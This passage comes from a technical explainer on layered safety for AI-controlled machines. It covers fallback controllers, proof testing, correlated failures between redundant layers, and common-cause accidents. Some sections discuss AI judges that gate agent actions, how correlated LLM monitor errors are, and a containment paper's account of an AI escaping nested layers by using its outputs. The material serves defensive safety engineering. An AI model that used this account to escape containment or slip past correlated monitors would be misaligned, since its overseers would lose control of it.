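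This check takes only a few multiplications, but the decision module is still a gate in the sense used here. If someone enters a wrong value in *P*, the module may switch too late for the simple controller to recover.

Verifying the simple fallback controller can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands. Hobbs and colleagues describe a related approach, in which the machine can always return to the last safe path it computed. These designs allow more capable fallbacks, but their safety depends more heavily on the checking code.

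### Moving the safety parts to separate hardware

Early Simplex systems ran all three parts as software on one computer, so an operating system crash could disable them all. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) addressed this in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* by dividing the system between software and hardware. Mohan and colleagues explain that this design moves the simple controller and the decision module to an FPGA, a separate chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The FPGA does not use the main computer's processor or operating system, so both parts keep running if the main computer crashes.

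Bak and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps balancing it. They injected faults into the software controller and the operating system, and the design withstood them. They also designed a pacemaker and compared its safety guarantees with those of an earlier model, but reported no fault injection for it.

The pendulum test supports separating the hardware. It is weaker evidence about a faulty gate, because the injected faults were in the complex controller and the software beneath it, while the decision module worked correctly. In *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture…*, Bak (2009) addresses errors in the decision module. Bak used model checking, which searches a system's possible states for violations of a rule, and then generated the hardware code from the checked design. This protects against mistakes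 in the logic, but a design that follows a wrong rule would still pass the check.

Separate cores on one processor are often a poor substitute for separate hardware. Jagtap and colleagues note that most commercial multicore chips share so much that a fault in a privileged core can change the power or clock settings of the whole chip. Full isolation then requires two boards, which adds cost. The restart-based designs described earlier avoid the second board, but only for machines that can stay safe during a reboot.

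Separate safety hardware can watch for more than dangerous motion. Mohan and colleagues built such hardware for a pendulum and also used it to time the control program on the main computer. Control software runs with very regular timing, so an intruder's extra code shows up as a delay, and the prototype could detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. Timing checks would not expose an old bug such as the sign error, because the program's normal timing has always included it.

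### Testing a layer that hardly ever acts

If the gate works well, the monitor may not have to act for years. During that time a brake can seize or a relay's contacts can weld together, and the machine will run normally until the monitor has to stop it. A *proof test* checks that such a standby layer still works.

The benefit of testing is easy to estimate. Suppose a brake develops a hidden fault at an average rate *r*, and a test at every interval *T* finds the fault so that someone can repair it. On average, a fault that arises between two tests lasts for half the interval. The brake's average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

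*rT*/2.

If a brake fails once in 100 years on average and is tested yearly, the average chance that it has already failed when it is needed is 1 in 200. With daily tests, the chance is about 1 in 73,000. With no tests over a 20-year life, it is nearly 1 in 10.

Some parts of a two-channel drive cannot be tested without interrupting the machine's work. For these, Werner and colleagues give maximum test intervals of one year for grade *d* and either three months or one day for grade *e*, depending on the circuit. The machine's control system must request the test and prevent further operation if the test is overdue. Using a safety path for everyday stops also tests it, because the machine fails to stop if the path is defective. But if the controller sends a speed of zero at the same moment, the motor stops anyway and the defect stays hidden.

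A test can reveal only the faults it triggers. On the bench arm, pressing the emergency stop each morning checks the brakes but not the speed sensor. A better test is to put a weight on the mat, run the arm at 0.35 m/s in a special mode that bypasses the gate, and measure how long the monitor takes to stop it. The arm should be tested in both directions, in case the monitor, like the gate, fails to account for negative speeds.

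*Fault injection* means creating a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. What it tests depends on where engineers inject the fault. Wen and Tan's console commands directly set the flag that a diagnostic check would set after finding a fault, so they test whether the system reacts correctly to the flag, but not whether the check would find a real fault. Pulling out a wire, which their test plan also includes, tests both. Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points in its work, comparing what the robot does with the approved exit plan, and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator.

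Outsiders can seldom repeat such tests. A proposal published online in 2026 would let anyone rerun tests and compare results for a device that sits between a robot's controller and its motors and caps speed, acceleration, effort and position. A machine-readable contract would specify the device's units, operating modes and stopping behaviour, and a shared set of tests would send it forbidden and malformed commands. The first version still needed funding, and the proposal's author wondered whether needless stops would tempt people to bypass the device.

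The results would include the device's median, 95th-percentile and 99th-percentile response times. These would make devices easier to compare, but the timing condition needs an upper limit. If 99% of trips on the bench arm begin braking within 60 ms, one trip in 100 may still let the arm exceed 0.60 m/s.

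## How much safety a second layer adds: the argument and the arithmetic

A monitor that brakes too late on one trip in 100 still stops the machine in time on the other 99. If the gate in front of it misses one unsafe command in 1,000, and the two layers fail independently, both fail on one unsafe command in 100,000. Experiments show that software layers often do not fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates can give the wrong answer.

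### The defence-in-depth argument

The argument for defence in depth has four premises:

1. Every protective layer has faults, including some that nobody has found.
2. Different layers have different faults.
3. Harm occurs only if every layer fails on the same occasion.
4. An added layer does not create new dangers as large as the ones it removes.

Together, these suggest that a second layer makes a machine safer, but they do not show by how much, because two layers with different faults may still fail on many of the same occasions.

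The argument for a second layer comes from nuclear safety. Littlewood and Rushby describe how reactors are commonly given several protection channels that measure physically different things, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate. Designers expect to make mistakes in each channel, but hope that channels this different will not fail on the same demand.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) applies the argument to testing an AI that might be at least as capable as a person. Such an AI could discover security holes its developers did not know about, so its container has to hold even if some parts are vulnerable. The paper proposes nested layers, such as a restricted program environment inside a virtual machine, which the AI would have to break through one at a time. Detectors would alert the developers to the first break so they could shut the AI down before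 it got further.

Babcock and colleagues also identify two routes by which the AI could use its outputs to gain high-level control without breaking each layer in turn. The bench arm has a similar gap. Its monitor responds only to fast movement while someone is on the floor mat, so it would not stop the arm from slowly lowering a phone into water. The gate is the only layer against that hazard, so there is no second failure probability to multiply by. A second layer can also cause accidents, for example by stopping a machine at a bad moment, which reduces its net benefit.

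### Multiplying the bench arm's layers

For the hazard that both layers do cover, suppose as before that the arm's AI makes an unsafe proposal every 100 hours, or 10<sup>−2</sup> per hour. The gate misses a fraction *p* = 10<sup>−3</sup> of these, and the monitor fails on a fraction *q* = 10<sup>−2</sup> of its demands. If the two are independent, and every unsafe movement that nothing stops counts as harm, the rate of harm is

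*λ* × *p* × *q* = 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour.

Now suppose that 5% of the gate's misses have a cause that also disables the monitor. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor, *β*. The monitor certainly fails on that 5%, and on the rest it fails at its usual rate, so the rate of harm becomes

*λ* × *p* × [*β* + (1 − *β*) × *q*] = 10<sup>−5</sup> × (0.05 + 0.0095) ≈ 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour.

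| Situation | Rate of harm per hour | Average time between harms, one arm | Average time between harms, 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and monitor fail independently | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1,100 years | 14 months |
| 5% of gate misses also disable the monitor | 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 190 years | 10 weeks |
| Gate works as usual, no monitor | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 11 years | 4 days |
| Gate passes everything, monitor works as usual | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 14 months | 10 hours |

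With a shared cause, improving the monitor has little effect. Making its own failures ten times rarer would lower the rate only from 6.0 to 5.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Halving the shared fraction to 2.5% would lower it to 3.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> with the original monitor.

The last row of the table shows a gate with a serious bug. The monitor still prevents 99% of the harm, but every unsafe command now reaches it instead of one in 1,000. A monitor that was reliable enough as a backup may be far too unreliable as the only protection.

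If nobody knows how the failures are related, the two probabilities give only a wide range for how often both layers fail together. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses a classical result that two overseers cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. For the bench arm, both layers could fail on as many as one demand in 1,000. The rate of harm would then be 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, the same as without the monitor. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a spectrum from layers that never fail together to layers that always do, with independence as a single point on it.

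Testing cannot easily show where on the spectrum a machine lies. To be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, a company would need about 30 million hours without harm, or more than three years of continuous running for 1,000 arms. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very low failure rates. They do not think subjective arguments are strong enough either.

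### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities works better for worn-out hardware than for faulty software. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that hardware parts can wear out independently, which makes duplicating them very effective, but that this does not automatically hold for design mistakes.

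*N-version programming* was an attempt to get the same benefit for software. Several teams separately write their own versions of a program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

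Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

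Individually, the versions were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 127 tests given their separate failure rates, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight versions failed at once.

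The number of shared failures varied widely between pairs of versions. Version 25 failed on 97 tests and version 3 on 2,297. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about 0.2 on average, but they shared 94. With version 25 as the gate and version 3 as its backup, the backup would have failed on 97% of the demands that the gate missed, even though its overall failure rate was only 0.23%. These two versions came from different universities. Version 24 failed on 260 tests, but never on the same test as any version from the other university. A designer who knew only the 27 failure rates could not have told which pairs would tend to fail together.

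Versions with the same mistake did not always fail on the same tests. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong after rounding. This mistake made more than one version fail on the same test only eight times. Other programmers, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the possible arrangements. This made one version fail on 231 tests and another on 37, and the first version failed on all 37 of those tests.

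Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. They do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They also note that their experiment covered one small problem, with versions of 327 to 1,004 lines. The experiment shows that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is useless.

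Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They used five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, the versions would have shared 115 failures if they had failed independently, but they shared 429. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the AI system did not remove the problem.

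Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Some of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad version, which accounted for more than half of all single-version failures. Voting cannot help on a test where two of the three versions give the same wrong answer, and the worst groups failed on 419 tests.

### Why hard demands defeat both layers

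*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a model in which separately written programs fail together because some demands are harder than others. For each demand *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a program written for the job would fail on *x*. The average of *θ* over all demands is a typical program's probability of failure on demand, *p*.

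If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular demand is *θ*(*x*)<sup>2</sup>. Averaging this over all demands gives

P(both fail) = *p*<sup>2</sup> + Var(*θ*),

where Var(*θ*) is the variance of the difficulty. A variance is never negative, so on average the two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The only exception to "more often" is when every demand is equally hard. The teams do not have to communicate or copy from each other for this to happen.

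Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both.

The same calculation applies to the bench arm if *θ* is the chance that a layer fails under given conditions. Suppose that on 10% of demands a colleague is kneeling behind a trolley at the edge of the mat. The camera sees less of them and the mat registers less of their weight. Under these conditions the gate misses 1% of unsafe commands and the monitor fails 10% of the time. Neither fails otherwise. Their overall failure probabilities are still one in 1,000 and one in 100, but the chance that both fail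 is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10<sup>−4</sup>,

which is ten times the product. The covariance is the difference, 9 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. The layers share no sensor, code or power supply, and when the colleague is kneeling they even fail independently. They fail together more often overall because the same posture makes both jobs harder.

If the mat instead has trouble only with people who stand on one leg in full view of the camera, the two layers never fail together, and the covariance is −10<sup>−5</sup>. Two layers can therefore fail together less often than independent layers would. Littlewood and Povyakalo doubt that designers could ever be certain that a particular pair does so.

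### Text rules and AI judges

Similar results have appeared for gates that check what AI agents do on computers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and several AI judges on 560 actions that a gate should block. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 1.4% of actions, and in fact both missed 1.3%. Two judges from the same company each missed 10.5%, so independence would put their shared misses at 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%.

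Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

*n* = ln P(all fail) / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Two independent layers give *n* = 2. If passing an action to a human counts as a miss, any two of the four main judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. By the same formula, the bench arm's gate and monitor are worth about 1.7 layers when 5% of the gate's misses also disable the monitor.

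The rules failed at different times from the judges, but they still missed 52.9% of one set of actions, which involved cloud services and other areas the rules did not target. Adding rules for cloud services cut the overall miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A layer's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. Yang found no clear link between the rules' failures and the judges' failures, but this does not establish that they were independent, and nobody in the test was trying to find actions that would get past both.

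AI monitors may not become more independent as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared 15 models' answers with judgements read from their internal activity. Using the internal judgements reduced the share of false claims accepted by both models in a pair from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because these judgements were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors.

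### What to claim when the covariance is unknown

Littlewood and Povyakalo describe discussions with engineers who were seeking a licence for a real two-channel protection system. The engineers claimed a failure probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> by multiplying 10<sup>−4</sup> for one channel by 10<sup>−2</sup> for the other. They admitted that the channels' failures might be somewhat related, but thought their estimates for each channel were cautious enough to make up for it. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that the engineers measured neither how cautious those estimates were nor how optimistic it was to assume independence, so they couldn't know that one offset the other.

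They propose that an assessor state a doubt, *d*, which is the probability that the channels are worse than independent. In that case the pair might be no better than its better channel. If the failure probabilities are known and *p*<sub>A</sub> is the smaller,

P(both fail) ≤ (1 − *d*) × *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + *d* × *p*<sub>A</sub>.

If an assessor is 90% sure that the bench arm's layers are at least as good as independent, the bound rises from 10<sup>−5</sup> to about 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. The assessor can then claim only a ninefold improvement over the gate alone, although the monitor stops 99% of what reaches it.

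Successful tests of the whole system reduce the doubt. For channels with failure probabilities of 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−3</sup>, supporting a claim of 10<sup>−6</sup> takes 43,667 demands without a failure if the initial doubt is 10%, but only 1,055 if it is 1%. A single bench arm would take about 500 years to meet 43,667 demands in ordinary work, so its makers would have to create the demands artificially and show that they resembled real ones.

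### A layer that may have no faults at all

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one of the layers is very simple. They developed it for Sizewell B, where either the complex primary system or the simple, hard-wired secondary one can shut down the reactor, so a shutdown fails only if both systems fail.

For the primary system, channel A, they use an ordinary probability of failure on demand, *p*<sub>A</sub>. For the secondary system, channel B, they use the probability that it is imperfect, *p*<sub>B</sub>. This means the chance that B contains any design fault that could ever make it fail when needed. The argument then runs as follows:

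1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × *p*<sub>B</sub>.
3. Once *p*<sub>A</sub> is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The first factor is therefore just *p*<sub>A</sub>.
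4. It follows that P(system fails) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The third step would not work with two ordinary failure probabilities, because if B fails on a demand, the demand is probably a hard one, and A is more likely to fail too. But whether B contains a fault does not depend on how hard the demand is.

The bound is cautious because it allows for an imperfect B that fails every time A does. It is also an average over all the versions of B that the same development process might have produced. Littlewood and Rushby interpret *p*<sub>B</sub> as the fraction of those versions with a fault. With *p*<sub>A</sub> = 10<sup>−3</sup> and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 10<sup>−2</sup>, the bound is 10<sup>−5</sup>. With 99 out of 100 versions of B, the pair would never fail through a design fault, and with the remaining version it might fail as often as A alone. A company that puts the same monitor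 in 1,000 robot arms doesn't spread this risk, because either all of the arms have the fault or none do.

### When the common cause dominates

In practice, nobody knows *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails a test, the assessor may suspect that its developers misunderstood the safety requirements, and B has to meet the same requirements. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that a shared problem makes both channels useless. With probability *C* the system then fails for certain, and otherwise the earlier bound applies:

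P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *C* + *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>.

The capital letters stand for the assessor's estimates. The shared problem might be a common sensor or a wrong requirement, among other things.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10<sup>−5</sup> as a cautious value for *C*. British nuclear guidance recommends the same figure as the lowest probability anyone should claim for common-cause faults. The table combines this value with several estimates for the two channels, starting with the 10<sup>−3</sup> required of Sizewell B's primary system.

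| *P*<sub>A</sub>, complex channel fails | *P*<sub>B</sub>, simple channel is imperfect | Product | Bound with *C* = 10<sup>−5</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 1.001 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1 (known fault) | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1.01 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |

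When both estimates are 10<sup>−3</sup>, the common cause makes up 91% of the bound. Making each channel ten times better would reduce the bound by only 9%. At that point, looking for things the channels share makes more sense than continuing to improve either one.

An assessor can do without *C*, but the result is then a statement of confidence instead of a single probability. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the method, which Littlewood and Povyakalo developed, as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 10<sup>−4</sup> and 90% confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is too. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10<sup>−8</sup>.

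The estimate of *P*<sub>A</sub> has better support than that of *P*<sub>B</sub>. Random tests that match real demands can support a value of *P*<sub>A</sub> down to about 10<sup>−4</sup>. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *P*<sub>B</sub> between 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup> credible after a formal proof and other checks, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing *P*<sub>B</sub>. They also leave out hardware failures, which are easy to add to the calculation and could matter more than design faults on the bench arm. If the brake described earlier were tested once a year, it would be stuck on about one demand in 200.

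### Which layer should be the simple one

Littlewood and Rushby adapt the bound for machines that run continuously under a monitor, as the bench arm does. If the operating part breaks a safety rule at a rate *F*<sub>A</sub>, and the monitor is imperfect with probability *P*<sub>B</sub>, then

rate of undetected violations ≤ *M* + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where *M* is the rate of failures due to anything the two share.

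On the arm, the operating part is the AI and its gate together. *F*<sub>A</sub> is 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour with a working gate and 10<sup>−2</sup> with a gate that passes everything. If the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of a design fault, the second term is 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour with the working gate and 10<sup>−5</sup> with the faulty one. The faulty gate makes the bound 1,000 times worse, but the monitor still gets full credit because the bound doesn't assume that the gate is free of bugs.

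The outcome is different if the designers claimed perfection for the gate and treated the monitor as the ordinary, fallible channel. When someone finds a bug in the gate, *p*<sub>B</sub> becomes 1 and the bound becomes *C* + *P*<sub>A</sub>, which is no better than the monitor alone. Littlewood and Rushby state that a fault found during the final assessment destroys the claim of perfection and that the channel "must be replaced in its entirety".

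The gate with the sign error still blocks every fast swing to the right. To take credit for that, the designers would have to estimate how often the gate fails and, once again, the covariance between its failures and the monitor's. Both numbers would also change if the AI learned to favour swings to the left.

Fixing the bug is not enough to restore the old value of *p*<sub>B</sub>. The development process let at least one fault through, and there may be others, as there were in the Therac-25. The repaired gate needs a new assessment, and until then the safety claim has to rest on the monitor and the arm's physical limits.

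### Channels that are almost perfect

Perfection is very hard to demonstrate by testing. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) report their earlier finding that if an assessor starts with only limited beliefs about a channel, in the worst case even an infinite run of successful tests does not increase confidence that it is perfect. The channel could instead have a fault that almost never causes a failure.

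Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, which means a probability of failure on demand below some very small number *ε*. Both explanations for a long run of successes then count in the channel's favour. If *p*<sub>B</sub> is now the chance that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ *ε* × (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

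The first term covers the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel, and the second is the same as before.

They choose *ε* from the number of demands a system will meet in its lifetime. A reactor's protection system might face two a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, *ε* should be about 10<sup>−4</sup>. Claiming a failure probability this low is much weaker than claiming perfection. With *p*<sub>A</sub> = 10<sup>−3</sup> and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 10<sup>−2</sup>, the bound is 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, compared with 10<sup>−5</sup> if *p*<sub>B</sub> were the chance of any fault at all. But testing can do more to support the weaker claim.

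Quasi-perfection also depends on how many demands the monitor faces, which in a machine with a gate depends on the gate. Suppose 1,000 bench arms run for ten years. With working gates, their monitors face about 880 demands in total, so a failure probability per demand, *ε*, of about 10<sup>−5</sup> gives a 99% chance that no monitor ever fails. If an update introduces a bug that makes every gate pass everything, the same monitors would face about 880,000 demands over ten years and, at the same *ε*, would fail about nine times.

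## Causes that disable several layers at once

If an update breaks the gate, the monitor has to act more often, and if the update breaks the monitor too, only the physical limits are left. To guard against such common causes, designers have to find out what the layers share, which is usually code, requirements, sensors, power, a processor or maintenance.

### Shared code and shared requirements

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, veered off course and broke up less than a minute after launch. It carried an active inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's orientation and motion, and a backup with identical hardware and software. Both ran a routine that converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The routine came from the older Ariane 4, where the number had always fitted, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed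 faster and the number grew too large. The backup shut down first, and the active system followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then treated the active system's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The routine did nothing useful after lift-off. The official inquiry traced the shutdowns to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. Shutting down a computer with a random fault and switching to a healthy one makes sense, but when both computers have the same software fault, this response shuts down both.

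A mistake in the requirements led to a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340, registration G-VATL, on 8 February 2005, so separately written software would not have prevented it. The aircraft was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines lost power. As Littlewood and Rushby describe, the tanks feeding those engines were empty and those feeding the other two were very low, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks. They compared their condition, and the healthier one took charge. Both had known faults but met the minimum standard for flight. The one that counted as healthier could not send data to the rest of the aircraft, so its correct commands never reached the pumps.

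Another device measured the fuel levels independently and could generate a low-fuel warning. The aircraft's warning computer disregarded that warning because its logic accepted it only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since a working fuel computer had more sensor data. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

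The pumping and the warning failed together because both relied on the same wrong idea of when a fuel computer is healthy. The investigators recommended that the independent device always be able to trigger a warning. Littlewood and Rushby would rather monitor how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. That check would come from the aircraft's safety argument instead of the computers' specifications, and a bad distribution would have shown up much earlier in the flight than an empty tank.

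### Shared power, processors and maintenance

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned. The tsunami then flooded most of the generators and much of the switchgear that distributed their power. Two air-cooled generators stood above the water but were useless because their switchgear was in a flooded basement. A third, at Unit 6, kept working and supplied Units 5 and 6. The air-cooled generators therefore helped only where the equipment connecting them to the reactors also survived.

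Robots have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Physical AI* warns that a failure in shared scheduling, memory or power can disable both an AI model and its safeguards. A complete power cut is often less dangerous because it makes spring-loaded brakes close. A small drop in voltage can be worse because the processor may keep running while bits in its memory flip. An overheating chip can also slow itself down, delaying both a gate and an AI model that run on it. In Wen and Tan's emergency-stop prototype, the two processors share a chip, so a fault in its power supply could stop both.

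Maintenance can cause the same fault in parts that are otherwise independent. On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 flying from Miami to Nassau lost oil from all three engines. Mechanics had replaced an oil-system part on each engine the night before and left off the rubber seals every time. The crew at first suspected faulty gauges because it seemed so unlikely that three engines would lose their oil at once. All three engines stopped, but the crew restarted one and landed safely in Miami.

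### Filters that use the controller's own perception

The most important shared part in an AI-driven machine is often its perception, the software that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Suppose the bench arm's vision software mistakes a colleague's grey sleeve for part of the bench. The AI proposes a fast swing because it has no record of a person there. If the gate uses the same description, the error that led the AI to propose a dangerous swing also leads the gate to approve it.

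This can make a gate's measured reliability misleading. Suppose the arm's AI makes an unsafe proposal every 100 hours, and one in ten of these happens because the vision software has overlooked someone. A gate that uses the same software will miss all of those. Even if it misses only one in 1,000 of the rest, it misses about 10% overall. It would let an unsafe command through about every six weeks of continuous running, instead of the 11 years that a miss rate of one in 1,000 would imply. But if engineers test the gate by sending unsafe commands while a person stands in plain view, they will measure one miss in 1,000.

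A planner and a gate that share a map can also fail together. If someone moves a shelf after a robot has mapped the room, the planner may choose a path through the shelf, and a gate using the same old map will find the path clear. Some AI models also compress their sensor data into a *learned state*, a set of numbers that summarises what they need for the task. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that predict the consequences of actions, notes that this compression can discard information about a hazard while keeping enough to do the task well. A summary that is good for finding screwdrivers may leave out the hand beside them, and a gate that reads only the summary cannot detect the hand. The survey lists shared failures as a risk when one model both predicts the future and scores the proposed actions.

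Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, measured what happens when a controller and its filter share a wrong estimate of the robot's position. The filter was a *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly a robot may use up its remaining distance from an obstacle. In simulation, a drone's controller tried to fly straight through an obstacle to its goal. They ran 1,000 trials at each level of error:

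| Drone's filter | Unsafe runs with a small estimation error | Unsafe runs with three times the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% |
| Standard filter, which trusts the estimate | 0.1% | 17.7% |
| Filter that allows for the largest possible error | 0% | 0% |

Even with the larger error, the standard filter prevented most of the unsafe runs, so it was still useful despite relying on a shared estimate. But its failure rate rose by a factor of 177 with no change to its code.

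Rober and colleagues also tested a robot dog that estimated its position from its own movements. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. With the standard filter, the robot entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in three of ten trials. With an error-aware filter, it never did. The researchers had given the error-aware filter limits that covered both errors, and such limits may be hard to get elsewhere. When a camera misses a person altogether, for example, there may be no useful limit on the error in the robot's picture of the room.

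A second filter that uses the same camera also cannot supply information the camera never captured. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a learned filter for a robot arm relied mainly on one camera view. It worked less well when the arm moved out of view, but its main failure was that it could not distinguish touching an obstacle from overlapping with it in the image, which had no depth information. A contact sensor would detect the touch directly.

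Some evidence favours sharing. *WAtcher* (2026) compares ways to give a robot's safety check a prediction of what a proposed action will do. On actions the robot's AI proposed, the check's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each type of answer, was 80.2% with only the current camera views, 83.0% with predictions from a separate model, and 85.3% with predictions from the AI itself. A check that shares the AI's predictions may therefore catch more on average. These scores do not measure how often the check fails because the AI's prediction is wrong, so it is unclear which version would work better as a second layer.

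*Physical AI* treats shared errors in state estimation as an open problem and recommends stating which observations and computing resources each safety requirement depends on. An attack can also be a common cause of failure, as when a printed patch in the camera's view misleads both the AI and its gate.

### Assuming the failure instead of estimating its probability

Nuclear regulators have dealt with common causes for longer than roboticists have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses digital systems that shut down reactors, and it assumes that such a system may contain a hidden design defect that disables all its redundant parts at once. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance for staff who review these systems, explains that all but the simplest are too complex to test fully. It lists three conditions that make redundant parts vulnerable:

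- identical requirements or designs, as with the wrong idea of a healthy computer on G-VATL
- identical copies of software, as on Ariane 5
- dependencies or interactions that nobody has identified, especially where systems share resources.

The NRC's staff think there is still too little experience with digital systems to estimate the probability of these failures reliably, according to *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), their proposal to the agency's commissioners. They would therefore not accept an argument that better design techniques had made a common-cause failure in an important system sufficiently rare, but would accept a cautious calculation of how much risk the failure would add.

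Under the earlier rule, from 1993, a company had to analyse each such failure together with every accident in the plant's safety report. If the failure could disable a safety function, the company had to provide a *diverse means*, which is another way to perform that function or a different protective one, and which the same defect is unlikely to affect. In May 2023, the commissioners approved a more flexible policy. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* (I&C means instrumentation and control) has four points:

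1. The applicant must assess the plant's defence in depth and diversity, in as much detail as the new system's importance to risk justifies.
2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-cause failure, using realistic assumptions about the plant, a risk assessment or both.
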